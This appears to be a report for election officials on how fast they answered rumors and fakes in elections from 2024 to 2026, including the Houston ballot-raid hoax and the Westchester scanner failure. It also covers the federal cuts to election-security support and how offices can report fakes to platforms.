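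Nobody has published the time of the first text, so the response time is unknown. Polling places were open from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., according to *Georgia Election Day 2026* (2026), The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's live coverage. About 63 percent of the voting day had passed when Charles's article appeared, and 80 percent had passed by the time of the radio report. Officials may have spoken before either report, but an afternoon warning would have been little help to a voter who received the text at 8 a.m. and drove to the wrong school at 9.

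Early voting reduced the damage because a false text about a polling place could not affect the more than 2.8 million Georgians who had already cast ballots. The remaining voters had to rely on the My Voter page, which was working before the texts went out. The page gives every voter the right address regardless of which false one they received, so Raffensperger did not need to collect and refute the texts one by one.

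He also answered a rumor that only "a few" people had reported, rather than waiting for it to trend. The same radio report covered a real change to voting hours. A school safety drill had delayed voting at an elementary school in Norcross by seven minutes, and officials were looking to keep that site open seven minutes longer. A voter who had learned that day to distrust all news of changes would have wrongly dismissed this one.

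### Twenty thousand ballots in Houston

On the same Tuesday, an account in the name of Jonathan Gregory posted on X that FBI agents had raided a Houston storage facility overnight and found more than 20,000 fraudulent ballots, all marked for Democrats. The post was laid out like a news story, with a byline, a dateline and three pictures.

The post went up on X at 7:45 a.m. Eastern, 15 minutes before polling places opened in Houston, according to the timestamp encoded in the post's ID number. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) links to a copy archived at 12:14 p.m. Eastern, and the site ran its news searches about half an hour later.

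The FBI's press office emailed Lead Stories the same day to say that the information was false and that "no election-related operation occurred." If Lead Stories saved the post before it wrote to the FBI, as fact-checkers normally do, the reply came at least four and a half hours after the post. By the 80-minute yardstick, an ordinary tweet would have received about nine-tenths of its views by then. The FBI may have answered another news organization earlier, but it was still replying to questions, so the public depended on journalists to pass on the denial.

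CCTV News, citing an American television report, put the number of shares at nearly 10,000. That is the only figure for reach in any of the cases from 3 November, and it does not show how many shares came before the denial.

According to CCTV News, the supposed FBI vehicle had the markings of the bureau's Atlanta office, and the ballots came from the San Francisco Department of Elections rather than Harris County, where Houston is. The pictures look like real photographs of other events with false captions, rather than generated images. An image generator could also put the wrong city's name on a van, but it would be less likely to reproduce a real San Francisco ballot. CCTV News does not say whether AI was involved, so the origin of the pictures remains unproven.

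Harris County could have answered half the story with the picture of the ballots alone, much as Bucks County did with its envelopes, but only the FBI could deny the raid.

The author may have meant the post as a joke. His Facebook page lists him as a comedian and gives his birthday as 1 April, but not all of his accounts carry a comedy disclaimer, and the post reads like a genuine crime report. Lead Stories had already debunked several of his made-up stories. An office that keeps a record of past rumors could add such accounts to the list it checks on election morning.

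By Saturday 7 November, during the count, a similar post had appeared, claiming that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had seized voting machines in Texas and Arizona. It too came from an account whose creator has a Facebook page in the "comedian" category. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) refuted it on Monday, at least two days after it appeared.

### The scanner failure in Westchester County

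When polling places opened in Westchester County, north of New York City, scanners across the county would not accept paper ballots. At 8:14 a.m., Katz (2026) reported the problem on a local business news site in *Problems reported with voting machines in Westchester*, adding that poll workers were collecting completed ballots in secure bags to count later. *Voting machine problems reported across Westchester County as ballots placed in bags* (2026), from the local television station News 12, reported the same information at 9:10. CBS News' *Ballot scanners down at most Westchester County polling sites, officials say* (2026) reported that the county executive had confirmed the outage at most sites.

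Officials could say what was happening, and what would happen to the ballots, within about three hours of the polls opening at six. They could not yet say why, and people online offered their own explanations. The AP collected posts that called the failure a Democratic plot. One theory was that someone had broken the machines on election day because Republicans vote then and Democrats vote early.

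The reported cause of the failure changed that afternoon. At 1:39 p.m., O'Bier (2026), in *Problem with paper ballots causes delays in New York's Westchester County*, described a fault in the barcode on the ballots. At 4:33 p.m., Katz (2026), in *Programming update led to Westchester election machine problems*, blamed a programming update and reported that the failure had affected every municipality in the county but one. Both accounts could be right, since an update could leave a scanner unable to read a barcode it had read before. But someone who already suspected a plot would think officials had changed their story.

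The programming explanation appeared more than ten hours after the polls opened. The county probably could not have been much faster without guessing, since engineers from the county and state election boards had been working on the problem since early morning. A wrong explanation at nine would have been worse than none. Maricopa County had been in the same position with its faint ballots in 2022.

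The best answer to the rumor came from Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican whose seat was on the ballot. "There's no shenanigans going on here," he told a news conference. He and his Democratic opponent, Cait Conley, both urged people to vote. In the online rumor, Lawler was the victim, so he had the most to gain from letting it spread. He also spoke while people were still voting, before he knew whether he would need to explain a loss.

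His statement did not answer every question. Katz (2026) reports in *Westchester ballot counting takes place in Arsdley* that a judge had to give permission before officials could move thousands of ballots to a secure warehouse, and that counting of the bagged ballots began in Ardsley at 11 a.m. on Wednesday. Bags of uncounted ballots in a warehouse could easily have prompted another rumor, but officials could point to the public court order if anybody asked who had moved the ballots and why.

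### No cloned election official on record

No cloned voice or generated video of an American election official from 2025 or 2026 appears to be on the public record. The scenario at the center of the Arizona exercise, in which staff get a false order in a voice they all know, therefore has no documented American case from those years. The AI item in CCTV News's roundup is the campaign ad with the invented scene between Governor Hochul and Mayor Mamdani. It came from the campaign of Bruce Blakeman, Hochul's Republican opponent, and had his name in the corner of the picture. The AP's election-day list leads with a broken scanner and some text messages.

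How much this proves depends on the kind of fake. Fact-checkers and reporters were looking for AI fakes in the week of the midterms, so a widely shared video of a secretary of state confessing to fraud would almost certainly have made the news. But if a deputy clerk got a fake voicemail, phoned the state office, learned that nobody there had called and went back to work, there might be no record of it outside her building. Offices have little reason to publicize such attempts, and some have good reason to keep them quiet.

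The New Hampshire robocall is therefore the only case here in which officials are known to have answered AI-generated content, and it imitated a president's voice, not an election official's.

### What made an answer quick or slow

Local offices answered fastest when they already had the fact they needed. Bucks County knew its own envelopes, and officials settled the Humble story and the Georgia IDs by checking the voter roll. Even a flawless AI-generated video of a Bucks County ballot room would have needed to show the right envelope. Envelopes offer limited protection, though, because the county mails them to every voter who asks for a ballot, and anybody can upload a photograph of one to an image generator. The next forger may do so, and the office will then have to rely on facts that outsiders can't see, such as ballot counts and door logs.

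Preparing an answer in advance also saves time, as Georgia's voter page and the FBI's formula did. When touchscreen rumors spread in the week before the 2026 midterms, officials had years of practice explaining that voters touch the wrong spot. David Becker, who runs the Center for Election Innovation and Research, compared the error to a mistyped phone message, Salina Post reported. Offices can't prepare such an answer for a fault nobody has seen before.

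A fast response also requires someone on duty. Raffensperger answered the Haitian-voter video on a Thursday night, five days before a presidential election, when his staff would have expected to work late. In New Hampshire, 13 overnight hours passed before Kathy Sullivan reported the calls, which was longer than the whole response took in Bucks County or Georgia.

Officials took longest where they did not yet have the facts, as in Westchester. No playbook can remove that cause of delay, but an office can shorten the part it controls by separating what it knows from what it is still checking. Officials there could have said "Your ballot is in a sealed bag and we will count it" at eight in the morning, when it was already true.

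The delay from legal review is harder to assess because no office in these cases has published when a draft went to its attorney and when it came back. In Westchester, the lawyers had other urgent work because the county needed a judge's permission to move ballots. On a bad election day, the same few people may have to handle the court, the press and the rumor.

When the side that would gain from a rumor denies it, the office may have to answer fewer times afterward because opponents find the denial harder to dismiss, though the first answer comes no sooner. Offices can prepare by asking both parties' local chairs, before voting starts, whether they would join the clerk in denying a false story.

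### The times side by side

Times in the table are Eastern. "None known" means no such statement appears in coverage of the case, and "by" marks a publication time, which can be later than the statement.

| Case | First known appearance | First state or local answer | First federal answer | Known reach | AI involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned Biden voice, New Hampshire | Sunday 21 January 2024, about 6:15 p.m. | Monday morning, under 18 hours | White House on Monday; FCC order to the phone company after 16 days | 9,581 calls | Yes, a voice clone |
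| Torn ballots, Bucks County | Thursday 24 October 2024, afternoon | Same afternoon, probably within 3 hours | Friday 25 October | Copies still on X on Friday | None reported; staged video |
| "Haitian voter", Georgia | Thursday 31 October 2024, afternoon | Thursday night, under 12 hours | Friday 1 November | Copies spreading widely on Friday | None reported; staged video |
| FBI-branded ballot video | Friday 1 November 2024 | None known | Saturday 2 November, under 2 days | Not known | Not established; voice over photographs |
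| "Vote remotely" news clip | Tuesday 5 November 2024 | None known | Same day | Not known | Not established |
| Polling place texts, Fulton County | Tuesday 3 November 2026, hour unknown | By 2:34 p.m. | None known | "A few voters" reported them | None reported |
| Ballot raid, Houston | Tuesday 3 November 2026, 7:45 a.m. | None known | Same day, probably after 4.5 hours or more | Nearly 10,000 shares | Not established; pictures probably reused |
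| Scanner failure, Westchester County | Tuesday 3 November 2026, 6 a.m. | Ballots going into bags by 8:14 a.m.; cause by 1:39 p.m., revised by 4:33 p.m. | None known | Not known | No; the fault was real |

An ordinary tweet gets half its views within 80 minutes, and no denial in the table is known to have come that quickly. Bucks County's may have, but based on the evidence it could also have taken up to several hours.

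These times are also probably close to the best that American offices can do. Every case except New Hampshire's began on a weekday in the last two weeks of a national campaign or on election day, when offices had extra staff and reporters were calling them about rumors. Most involved a state or county used to national attention. If a fake appeared on a Saturday during the canvass, in a county where two people were still checking signatures, far fewer staff would be available to answer it. In a close race, that is when a false story about the count would matter most.

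## What federal agencies did, and who does it now

Within about a day, federal agencies backed local officials' denials of the two staged videos of October 2024 and named Russia as the source. No county or state could have made that attribution on its own authority. By the 2026 midterms, the Trump administration had cut or closed most of the programs behind those statements, and states, nonprofits and volunteers had taken over part of the work.

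### The federal system in 2024

The system grew out of the 2016 election, when Russian actors tried to breach election systems in 21 states, according to CBS News. In January 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) classed election systems as critical infrastructure, alongside dams and power plants, which gave election offices access to the department's security services. Congress created CISA in 2018. Under the law quoted in *Fact-checking Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem on her agency's role in elections* (Sherman, 2026), the agency helps only "upon request", so no county had to take part.

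In 2023 and 2024, CISA carried out over 700 cybersecurity assessments and over 1,300 physical security assessments for local election offices, Norden told members of Congress. *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (Karnowski and Smyth, 2025) reports that CISA also ran tabletop exercises for them, some of which rehearsed a bomb threat or a sudden disinformation campaign on election day. CISA briefed state officials on foreign threats as well. Georgia received 30 federal threat briefings in 2020, its secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, said in NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*.

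On election day, CISA hosted a situation room where state and local officials, federal agencies, political organizations and election companies shared reports, according to The Washington Times (2021). EI-ISAC, which DHS also funded, passed warnings between offices all year and supplied tools such as software that blocks malicious websites. One local election official described to the Daily Herald "a highway traffic of information" with CISA, in which reports of inaccurate online claims went up through a liaison officer and warnings came back.

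This exchange helped with an item on CISA's checklist that a clerk can't answer alone, which is whether other places have the same fake.

The FBI had a task force on foreign influence operations. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) had the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which combined the intelligence agencies' findings and managed the procedure for deciding whom to tell about them. When an agency found a foreign operation, specialists judged whether the agency's evidence was credible. Senior officials from several agencies then decided whether to inform the target, state officials, Congress or the public. The first Trump administration introduced the procedure in 2019. It took the decision away from any single official, who might be tempted to release information selectively to help one candidate.

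### Naming a foreign state

Tracing a fake to a foreign government usually takes powers that election offices lack. The FBI can get a court order for account records, and intelligence agencies can intercept the communications of the people who ordered the fake. Outsiders can find partial evidence by recognizing a familiar style, as Darren Linvill did with the Georgia video, and technology companies publish their own findings about accounts they remove. But a resemblance to earlier work is weaker evidence than an intercepted order, and a county that accused Russia on that basis alone would be taking a large risk.

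Attribution added little to Bucks County's denial, which was based on the county's own materials. It was more useful to Georgia officials, who already knew to expect more Russian videos.

The agencies gave their conclusions but kept the evidence secret, so the public had to take their word. That worked as long as most officials in both parties trusted them. If half the country regarded an agency as partisan, its attributions would persuade few of the people who most need persuading, however good the intelligence.

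### The cuts of 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order on "ending federal censorship". CISA cited the order to justify a review of all its election work, according to AlterNet. The agency put on leave more than a dozen people who had worked on elections. Its acting director, Bridget Bean, wrote in a memo to staff that CISA had to "rescope" its election work to focus on cyber and physical security. In February, the Justice Department closed the FBI's foreign influence task force. In March, CISA cut $10 million from two cybersecurity programs, one of which supported election offices through EI-ISAC.

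The Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs EI-ISAC and a broader network for state and local governments, began charging for membership on 23 June 2025, according to a notice on its *Election Security Spotlight* (2020). That summer Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, dissolved the Foreign Malign Influence Center. In September, CISA told California it was leaving a task force that supported the state's county election offices.

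Several states voted on 4 November 2025 without the federal situation room. Paul Lux, a Florida election supervisor who then chaired EI-ISAC, said CISA had abandoned the room, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Elections Face Security Test as DHS Cuts Local Support* (2025). Nobody else offered a replacement that day. Pennsylvania, which was voting on whether to keep three state Supreme Court justices, turned to its state police and its own homeland security office.

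Altogether, CISA lost more than 1,000 employees, about a third of its staff, according to *Officials fear cybersecurity agency meant to protect US elections compromised by Trump* (2026), a ProPublica investigation that Raw Story republished. The president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million from the agency. In 2026 he also forced out the last three members of the Election Assistance Commission, according to the newspaper article *Trump Has Systematically Dismantled Election Security Efforts* (2026).

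Intelligence agencies kept watching foreign governments. Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026), published two days before the midterms, quoted a CNN report that US officials were tracking efforts by Russia, China and Iran to influence voters, but that cuts had hobbled their ability to share what they learned. The channels for sharing it were the weakest since 2016. Federal officials might therefore know that a video was Russian while election officials in the county it named did not.

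### What became of "Rumor vs. Reality"

It is unclear whether CISA's rumor page was still online in 2026. A copy from January 2025 links to the secretaries of state's "#TrustedInfo2024" page and cites federal announcements from the 2024 campaign, so CISA had not yet updated it for the next election. There is no sign that CISA maintained it afterward. *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (Coker, 2026) lists the threats and services in the agency's September 2026 election plan. The list covers hacking, voter databases and dishonest or careless insiders, but not answering rumors.

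The loss is modest for rumors about one county, which the page never covered, but greater for general rumors. For example, the page explained that someone who posts voter registration data has not necessarily hacked anything, because much of that data is public and often for sale. A clerk could link to that explanation instead of writing her own, and it came from an agency with no stake in her county's result.

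State pages and old playbooks that still point to CISA's page need another source. The Election Assistance Commission and the national associations of state officials publish general explanations. The Center for Internet Security has a rumor page, although part of it is about the center itself and the network sensors it supplies. An office would be safer keeping its own copy of whatever it relies on. Offices should also test every link before voting starts, since a denial that links to a missing page looks worse than one with no link.

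### What CISA offered before the midterms

In June 2026 a CISA spokesperson told Parks that the agency still gave election offices threat information, expertise and vulnerability scans on request, at no cost (*Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections*, 2026). The spokesperson did not say how many offices had received this help. Lux, a Republican, knew of no Florida county that had received help recently, and described "radio silence" when officials contacted the agency.

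The administration then returned to election security on 10 July, when DHS (2026) announced that states would have to adopt what it called "common-sense" measures before they could receive federal homeland security grants. FEMA, which pays out the money, said it would withhold 20 percent of each award until the state proved it had complied. One measure required everyone who administers elections to be a US citizen. A week later Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, promised a new election security plan within 30 days. In the same speech he pressed states to check their voter rolls against a federal citizenship database and threatened criminal charges against election chiefs who refused, according to Democracy Docket's *Trump admin will make states purge rolls or lose election security funding*.

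CISA held a call with state election officials on 10 August that lasted about an hour. *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*, by Landers and Adams, relies on three participants. Nick Andersen, the acting director, offered physical and cybersecurity assessments on request and told officials to go through the agency's regional directors. He and a colleague acknowledged that foreign actors were trying to influence the election but gave no specifics. When a secretary of state asked about tabletop exercises, system tests and intelligence briefings, some participants found the answer noncommittal. Another participant asked why states should trust an agency whose boss wanted to jail them.

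CISA released the plan on 24 September, 39 days after Mullin's deadline and five days after states' deadline for sending ballots to military voters. The 13-page plan offered services including exercise packages, testing, scanning and help from regional advisers. According to ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes too late* (2026), the plan named no specific threat from Russia, Iran or China for 2026. The plan also stated that DHS had "consistently supported" CISA's services to election officials, a claim many of those officials disputed.

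Kris Warner, West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, said that some of CISA's help had never stopped, including free checks of his public websites. Los Angeles County reported in November 2025 that it still got threat intelligence and security tests from CISA, though local offices now had to pay for some services. But Ryan Macias, a former CISA consultant, called the agency "literally nonexistent" on elections from 2025 to mid-September 2026. These accounts can all be true, because scanning a website is largely automatic and can continue after the election staff have gone, whereas briefings and exercises need people.

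### The argument over CISA's role

The administration presents the cuts as a return to the agency's proper job. "CISA has returned to its core mission to protect critical infrastructure," Mullin said in the announcement of the plan (Newsroom America, *DHS Releases 2026 Election Infrastructure Security Plan*, 2026). A DHS spokesperson told NOTUS that under President Biden the agency's growing budget had concealed "censorship, branding, and electioneering". Supporters date the alleged censorship to before Biden's presidency. The Federalist's *Propaganda Press Upset Trump Could Shut Down CISA's Election Censorship* (2025) argues that CISA, which Congress created to deal with cybersecurity, quickly became a censorship operation, above all during the 2020 election.

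This argument is strongest against CISA's contacts with social media companies about other people's posts, because a company may not feel free to ignore a government agency. It is much weaker against the rumor page, which did not remove anyone's posts. One could still fairly object that in 2020 a federal agency was publicly contradicting a candidate's claims about an election he was contesting, and that voters who believed him had reason to see it as taking sides. CISA would answer that the claims concerned voting systems, which were its responsibility, and that the facts supported it.

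Neither version of the argument explains the rest of the cuts. Blocking malicious websites and testing a county's network have nothing to do with speech, and Bean's memo described cyber and physical security as the work CISA should keep. The administration might reply that states should pay for their own security, which is a reasonable argument about budgets but separate from the one about censorship.

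State officials' views do not divide neatly by party. Raffensperger, a Republican, said that Georgia had received no federal threat briefings in 2026 and that coordination with CISA had been useful. Denny Hoskins, the secretary of state in Republican-led Missouri, had "the utmost confidence" that the administration could handle attacks. Steve Simon, Minnesota's Democratic secretary of state, criticized the cuts but said the country was not back where it was in 2016, since states had improved their defenses in the years between.

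Some officials had come to distrust DHS. Matt Crane, a former Republican clerk who heads the association of Colorado's county clerks, told Parks that he was "actively discouraging" counties from sharing information with the department. He pointed out that Heather Honey, its lead official on elections, had a history of spreading false claims about elections. ProPublica found that at least 75 career staff had left federal election work and that two dozen political appointees had come in, ten of whom had helped try to overturn the 2020 result. Two former officials also told ProPublica that in 2025 DHS appointees had asked CISA to secretly acquire a voting machine, hack it and report its findings for the White House. CISA's staff said they couldn't, and the appointees eventually dropped the request. The account rests on unnamed sources, but clerks would probably consider it when deciding whether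 to send DHS their network diagrams.

States that distrust federal agencies also tell them less. After the hack of Arizona's candidate portal in June 2025, Secretary of State Adrian Fontes delayed telling CISA because his office had "lost confidence" in the agency's good faith. During the delay, CISA could not have warned any other state facing the same hackers.

### Who does the work now

Most offices have turned to state and local agencies for help. In the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, 89 percent of local officials planned to coordinate with at least one other state or local agency, and 80 percent planned to work with the police. Only 6 percent said that state and local efforts had fully made up for the federal cuts.

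| Federal work in 2024 | Who did it in 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing | Private firms, at a cost of about $250,000 in Minnesota; Georgia's emergency management agency | Money in smaller states and counties |
| Tabletop exercises | Universities and nonprofits in Florida and Michigan; state agencies | A shared exercise across many states |
| Threat reports between offices | EI-ISAC for paying members; the Election Security Exchange, which former CISA staff helped launch | Offices that had not joined |
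| Election-day situation room | EI-ISAC's virtual room, planned for November 2026 without DHS | Federal reports, and most of the former members |
| Briefings on foreign operations | Nobody | Classified information |
| Public attribution | Researchers and companies, on public evidence or their own data | Intercepts, subpoenas and an official verdict |

By June 2026, after EI-ISAC started charging for a service that had been free, its membership was less than a fifth of what it had been. The loss to the warning network is greater than that figure suggests, because each office that leaves also stops reporting. The same fake might reach five neighboring counties, but if only one is a member, it will look like a local prank. At least 13 states have bought statewide memberships in the broader network that cover their local offices. Even so, Marci Andino, who runs EI-ISAC, told Parks that it was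 hard to let those offices know they could join for free.

In April 2026 Congress passed a budget with over $39.6 million for election security, including the EI-ISAC network. NPR's *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that in September Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Joe Morelle, both Democrats, complained that none of the money had arrived. They wrote that without it, EI-ISAC could not train offices that were unable to pay (Capitol Releases, 2026).

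States also cooperate directly. By a 2022 count, at least ten had joined a shared cybersecurity center that North Dakota started. It links state technology officials, who look for intrusions and may never see a fake video of a poll worker. An election office that wants warnings about rumors would do better to set up a group chat with neighboring counties and the state office, as officials did during the Arizona exercise. A group chat is free, and the clerk in the Sunday phone call example could have used one to learn within minutes whether voters in other counties had received such calls.

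Simon said intelligence briefings were "not something that we can just go to a store and buy". A governor can ask the FBI or a member of Congress for information, but nobody outside the federal government can declassify it.

Volunteers have taken up rumor control. 50501 Vets Election Watch checked rumors at six every morning and rated each one on a scale from true to false, with links to sources. On 2 November 2026, the day before the midterms, it rated as likely false a claim that the Justice Department was going to throw out California's mail ballots, and cited 60 sources. The site was quick and covered national stories that no county could answer, but it had no access to ballot logs, so it could only report what officials and courts had already made public. It describes itself as nonpartisan but shares its name with a protest movement against Trump, which is likely to put off his supporters.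 A county that linked to it during a recount would give one side grounds to accuse the county of bias.

### When a federal official makes the disputed claim

CISA's guide to starting a rumor page assumes that the federal government is a source of corrections, but in 2026 federal officials also made disputed claims about elections. In July, Mullin said that 250,000 noncitizens were registered to vote in four states, all of which had declined to share their voter data, according to Lucas (2026), in *Mullin Announces Major Steps for Election Security Following China Revelations*. His department had calculated the figure from public data. In February, his predecessor, Kristi Noem, had claimed that her department held federal authority over elections. Two legal experts told Sherman that the department had no power to oversee how states run elections.

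A playbook should first require staff to confirm that the official made the claim. Forgers put the FBI's name on several fakes in 2024, and faking a cabinet secretary with AI is as easy as faking a clerk. Staff can look for the original speech or document on a government site, or call a known contact at the agency using a number from the office's own list. A letter that demands records should go to the county attorney the same day. The claim may also be true. Rumors that the Justice Department was sending monitors to polling places in November 2026 were correct, and a county that denied them out of habit would have misinformed its voters.

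If the claim is real and concerns the county, the office should answer it from its own records, as it would answer anyone else's. A county clerk can't refute a figure for four states, but she can say how many voters are on her county's list, whether the department has sent her any names, and what state law requires her to do when it does. "We have asked for the list and will check every name on it" is a strong answer if it's true. The secretary of state should respond to the statewide figure, and the clerk's page can link to that reply.

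The office should leave out the official's motives, party and record. If a clerk writes that the secretary is lying, a dispute about records becomes one about politics, and people who trust the secretary have a reason to stop reading. Describing the claim ("a statement that 4,000 noncitizens are registered here") is also safer than leading with the name of the person who made it, though voters who search for the name still need to find the answer. The office doesn't need to reply to opinions about what the law should be, such as whether states should require proof of citizenship.

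Two of the four questions in CISA's guide have different answers here. The risk of spreading the claim hardly matters when a cabinet secretary has made it on national television, so there is little reason to stay silent. Legal review matters more, because the federal government may be the county's opponent in court. Just before the midterms, a federal judge dismissed a Justice Department suit that sought to block Alaska from certifying its Senate election. An office in that position should have its attorney read the statement before releasing it, which is a good reason to agree on standard wording in October.

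The hardest case for a county would be a presidential claim of foreign interference after a close race. According to News From The States' *Dems in Congress say they're wary Trump won't accept results of election* (2026), senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees spent October preparing for the president to make such a claim to discredit results he disliked, and they wanted intelligence officials to be reachable at once if he did. A county could not check the claim because it would rest on secret evidence, and it would be foolish for the county to declare that no foreign government had tried anything.

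The county can answer questions about the count by publishing the number of ballots and the number of voters who signed in, showing that the machine totals match a hand check of the paper ballots, and inviting both parties to watch. A foreign operation might have sent out fake videos, and even broken into a website, without altering any ballots, so the office should address claims of foreign interference separately from claims that votes were changed. If a federal agency says that someone changed votes in that county, the clerk should ask in writing which machines and ballots were affected, and on what date, and publish the request and any answer she is allowed to share.

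## Reporting fakes to social media platforms and AI companies

Denying a fake does not remove it. Copies of the Bucks County video were still on X a day after the board of elections disowned it, and county officials could not take them down. An election office can ask the platform hosting a fake to act, and it now also has reason to contact the companies whose AI tools people use to make fakes. Neither the platforms nor the AI companies have to comply unless a law or court order requires it.

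### Sending a report

On the Saturday before an election, a Facebook page might post a video in which a clone of the county clerk's voice says the polls close at five, when they close at seven. A deputy would save the link and a screenshot, then send Facebook a short report. A useful report gives the link, the false statement, the correct hours with a link to the county's own page, and the platform rule that the post breaks. The rule matters because the moderator will judge the post by the company's policies and probably knows nothing about the county.

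A clerk can most simply report a fake with the report button that every user has, but her complaint then joins the same queue as everyone else's. Facebook and Twitter opened special channels for election officials before the 2018 midterms, and staff in a secretary of state's office may know somebody at the company. A town clerk rarely does, so it may be quickest for her to call the state office.

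For the 2020 election, the Center for Internet Security, which runs EI-ISAC, offered a mailbox where officials could send links to fakes. The center's staff passed the links to the platforms, to CISA and to the Election Integrity Partnership, a group led by researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington who were tracking election rumors. One email could reach several companies, and the staff could notice when counties in different states reported the same fake. CISA also forwarded officials' reports to the companies, a practice it called switchboarding, but it had stopped by the 2022 midterms.

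Little of this relay remained after the federal cuts and EI-ISAC's move to paid membership, and Stanford had wound down its part of the research. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes sources who saw federal cooperation with industry weakening as well. An office whose playbook still lists the mailbox should send it a test message before voting starts.

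The companies have pulled back too. In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, the big technology companies promised to keep deceptive AI content from harming that year's elections. In an interview for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center said that, as far as he could tell, the agreement's website was gone. He thought some companies still trained election officials, but not nearly enough.

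### What the platform may do

If a moderator agrees that a post breaks the rules, the company can delete it and may suspend the account. If the post is misleading but permitted, the company can label it or show it to fewer people. Companies also often take no action, and the election office can't tell this apart from a post being shown to fewer people.

The best published figures are from 2020, when the Election Integrity Partnership checked what had happened to the links it reported to Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok. The companies had acted on 35 percent of them, labeling 21 percent, removing 13 percent and putting 1 percent behind a click-through warning. TikTok removed 64 percent of the links reported to it. Many of the reports concerned broad claims of fraud, so the companies were probably more likely to act on a simple false claim about poll closing times than the overall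 rate suggests.

A matching count for 2022 is hard to find. The partnership's *Platform Policy Analysis 2022* (2022) assessed the companies' written policies. PolitiFact also reviewed the rules that year and found it hard to tell what a company would remove, label or downgrade. Even a clear policy could change quickly without users noticing.

No large platform publishes how long it takes to act on a report from an election office. X suspended the account behind the FBI-branded ballot video about two days after the post went up. Most of a post's audience sees it within hours, so removing it after two days mainly stops people from finding it later. That is still useful when the fake gives a false poll closing time, because a video posted on Saturday can do the most harm to a voter who sees it on the afternoon of Election Day.

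### *Murthy v. Missouri*

Critics saw these reports as indirect censorship, arguing that the government may not get Facebook to silence a speaker it may not silence itself. Missouri and Louisiana sued the Biden administration in 2022, along with several social media users whose posts about COVID-19 or the election had been restricted. A federal judge barred much of the government from urging platforms to take down protected speech. An appeals court narrowed the order but applied it to the White House, the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the FBI and eventually CISA. The Supreme Court suspended the order in October 2023 while it considered the case.

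On 26 June 2024 the justices ruled, six to three, that the plaintiffs had no standing because they had not shown the kind of injury that lets a person sue. To get an order about future conduct, they had to show that a particular platform was likely to restrict one of them soon because of a particular agency's actions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had often acted before officials contacted them. Much of the contact had also ended by the time of the lawsuit. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought that at least one plaintiff had shown enough, given the White House's pressure on Facebook.

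The Court therefore never decided when a request becomes coercion. A month earlier, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, it had held unanimously that officials may not threaten private companies into punishing speech. That ruling gives little guidance on whether officials may email a platform a link and a correction.

The case closest to a county's situation is from California. After the 2020 election, staff of the secretary of state reported a tweet in which Rogan O'Handley, a conservative commentator, called election fraud rampant and demanded an audit of every California ballot. Twitter labeled the tweet and later suspended his account. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, ruled in *O'Handley v. Weber* that the state had acted lawfully, because it had made a request without threats and Twitter had applied its own rules. The tweet was still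 a poor choice to report, because it made no specific claim that an official could check and much of it was a demand that any citizen is entitled to make.

President Trump's order on "ending federal censorship" forbids federal employees from using government resources for conduct that would unconstitutionally restrict speech. Such conduct was already illegal, so the order changed little legally, but a cautious federal employee could take it as a reason to avoid any contact with platforms.

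The government settled the Missouri lawsuit in March 2026. A ten-year consent decree bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening social media companies with penalties to make them suppress the plaintiffs' protected speech.

Neither the order nor the decree binds a county clerk, though state law may. Since 2023 Florida has barred government bodies from asking platforms to remove content, with exceptions for matters such as crimes and imminent danger. A Florida election supervisor would need the county attorney's opinion before election day on whether a fake poll closing time fits an exception. In other states, the safest report gives the facts, cites the platform's rule, makes no threats and leaves the decision to the company. The office should keep a copy, because the losing side in a close race may request it under the public records law.

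### Platform rules for the 2026 midterms

The platforms' rules are strictest about false voting instructions, which are also the claims a clerk can most easily refute. States United's *Social Media Policies*, compiled with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, lists Meta's ban on false or misleading posts about election dates, places, times and eligibility. YouTube, TikTok and X have had similar bans. The rules on claims of election fraud are much looser. YouTube, for instance, stopped removing false claims about the 2020 result in June 2023.

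Meta changed the most between the two elections. In January 2025 it announced the end of its fact-checking program in the United States. Meta had shown posts to fewer people when outside fact-checkers rated them false, but the user-written notes that replaced those ratings do not reduce a post's reach. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that Meta promised to label AI-generated ads, identify other AI content from provenance data, disrupt deceptive campaigns and offer public figures extra account security for the midterms. Bernard found nothing in Meta's statement about safeguards for its own AI tools.

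Google has rules against election misinformation on YouTube and lets politicians use a tool that looks for videos with their likeness. An elections director who appears in a fake would want the same help. In 2024, Accountable Tech found that only two of the ten platforms it reviewed, TikTok and Snapchat, prohibited deceptively manipulated media of public figures. Since January 2026, a joint venture controlled mostly by American investors has run TikTok's U.S. business, including its moderation.

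X relies heavily on its users. In 2023 its owner, Elon Musk, cut the team that worked on election integrity. In 2024 he created an "Election Integrity Community" on the site, and false claims of voter fraud spread there, according to Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*.

The companies' staffing is harder to establish than their rules because they seldom say how many people work on U.S. elections. Pitt Cyber's tracker cites New York Times reporting that Meta ran no election "war room" in 2024, unlike in earlier years. Tech Policy Press' *Tracking Social Media Platforms' Fluctuating Approaches to US Elections* calls the platforms' approaches "nearly impossible to follow". Because an election office can't confirm that a company has a team in place, it should assume that nobody there will answer on a Sunday.

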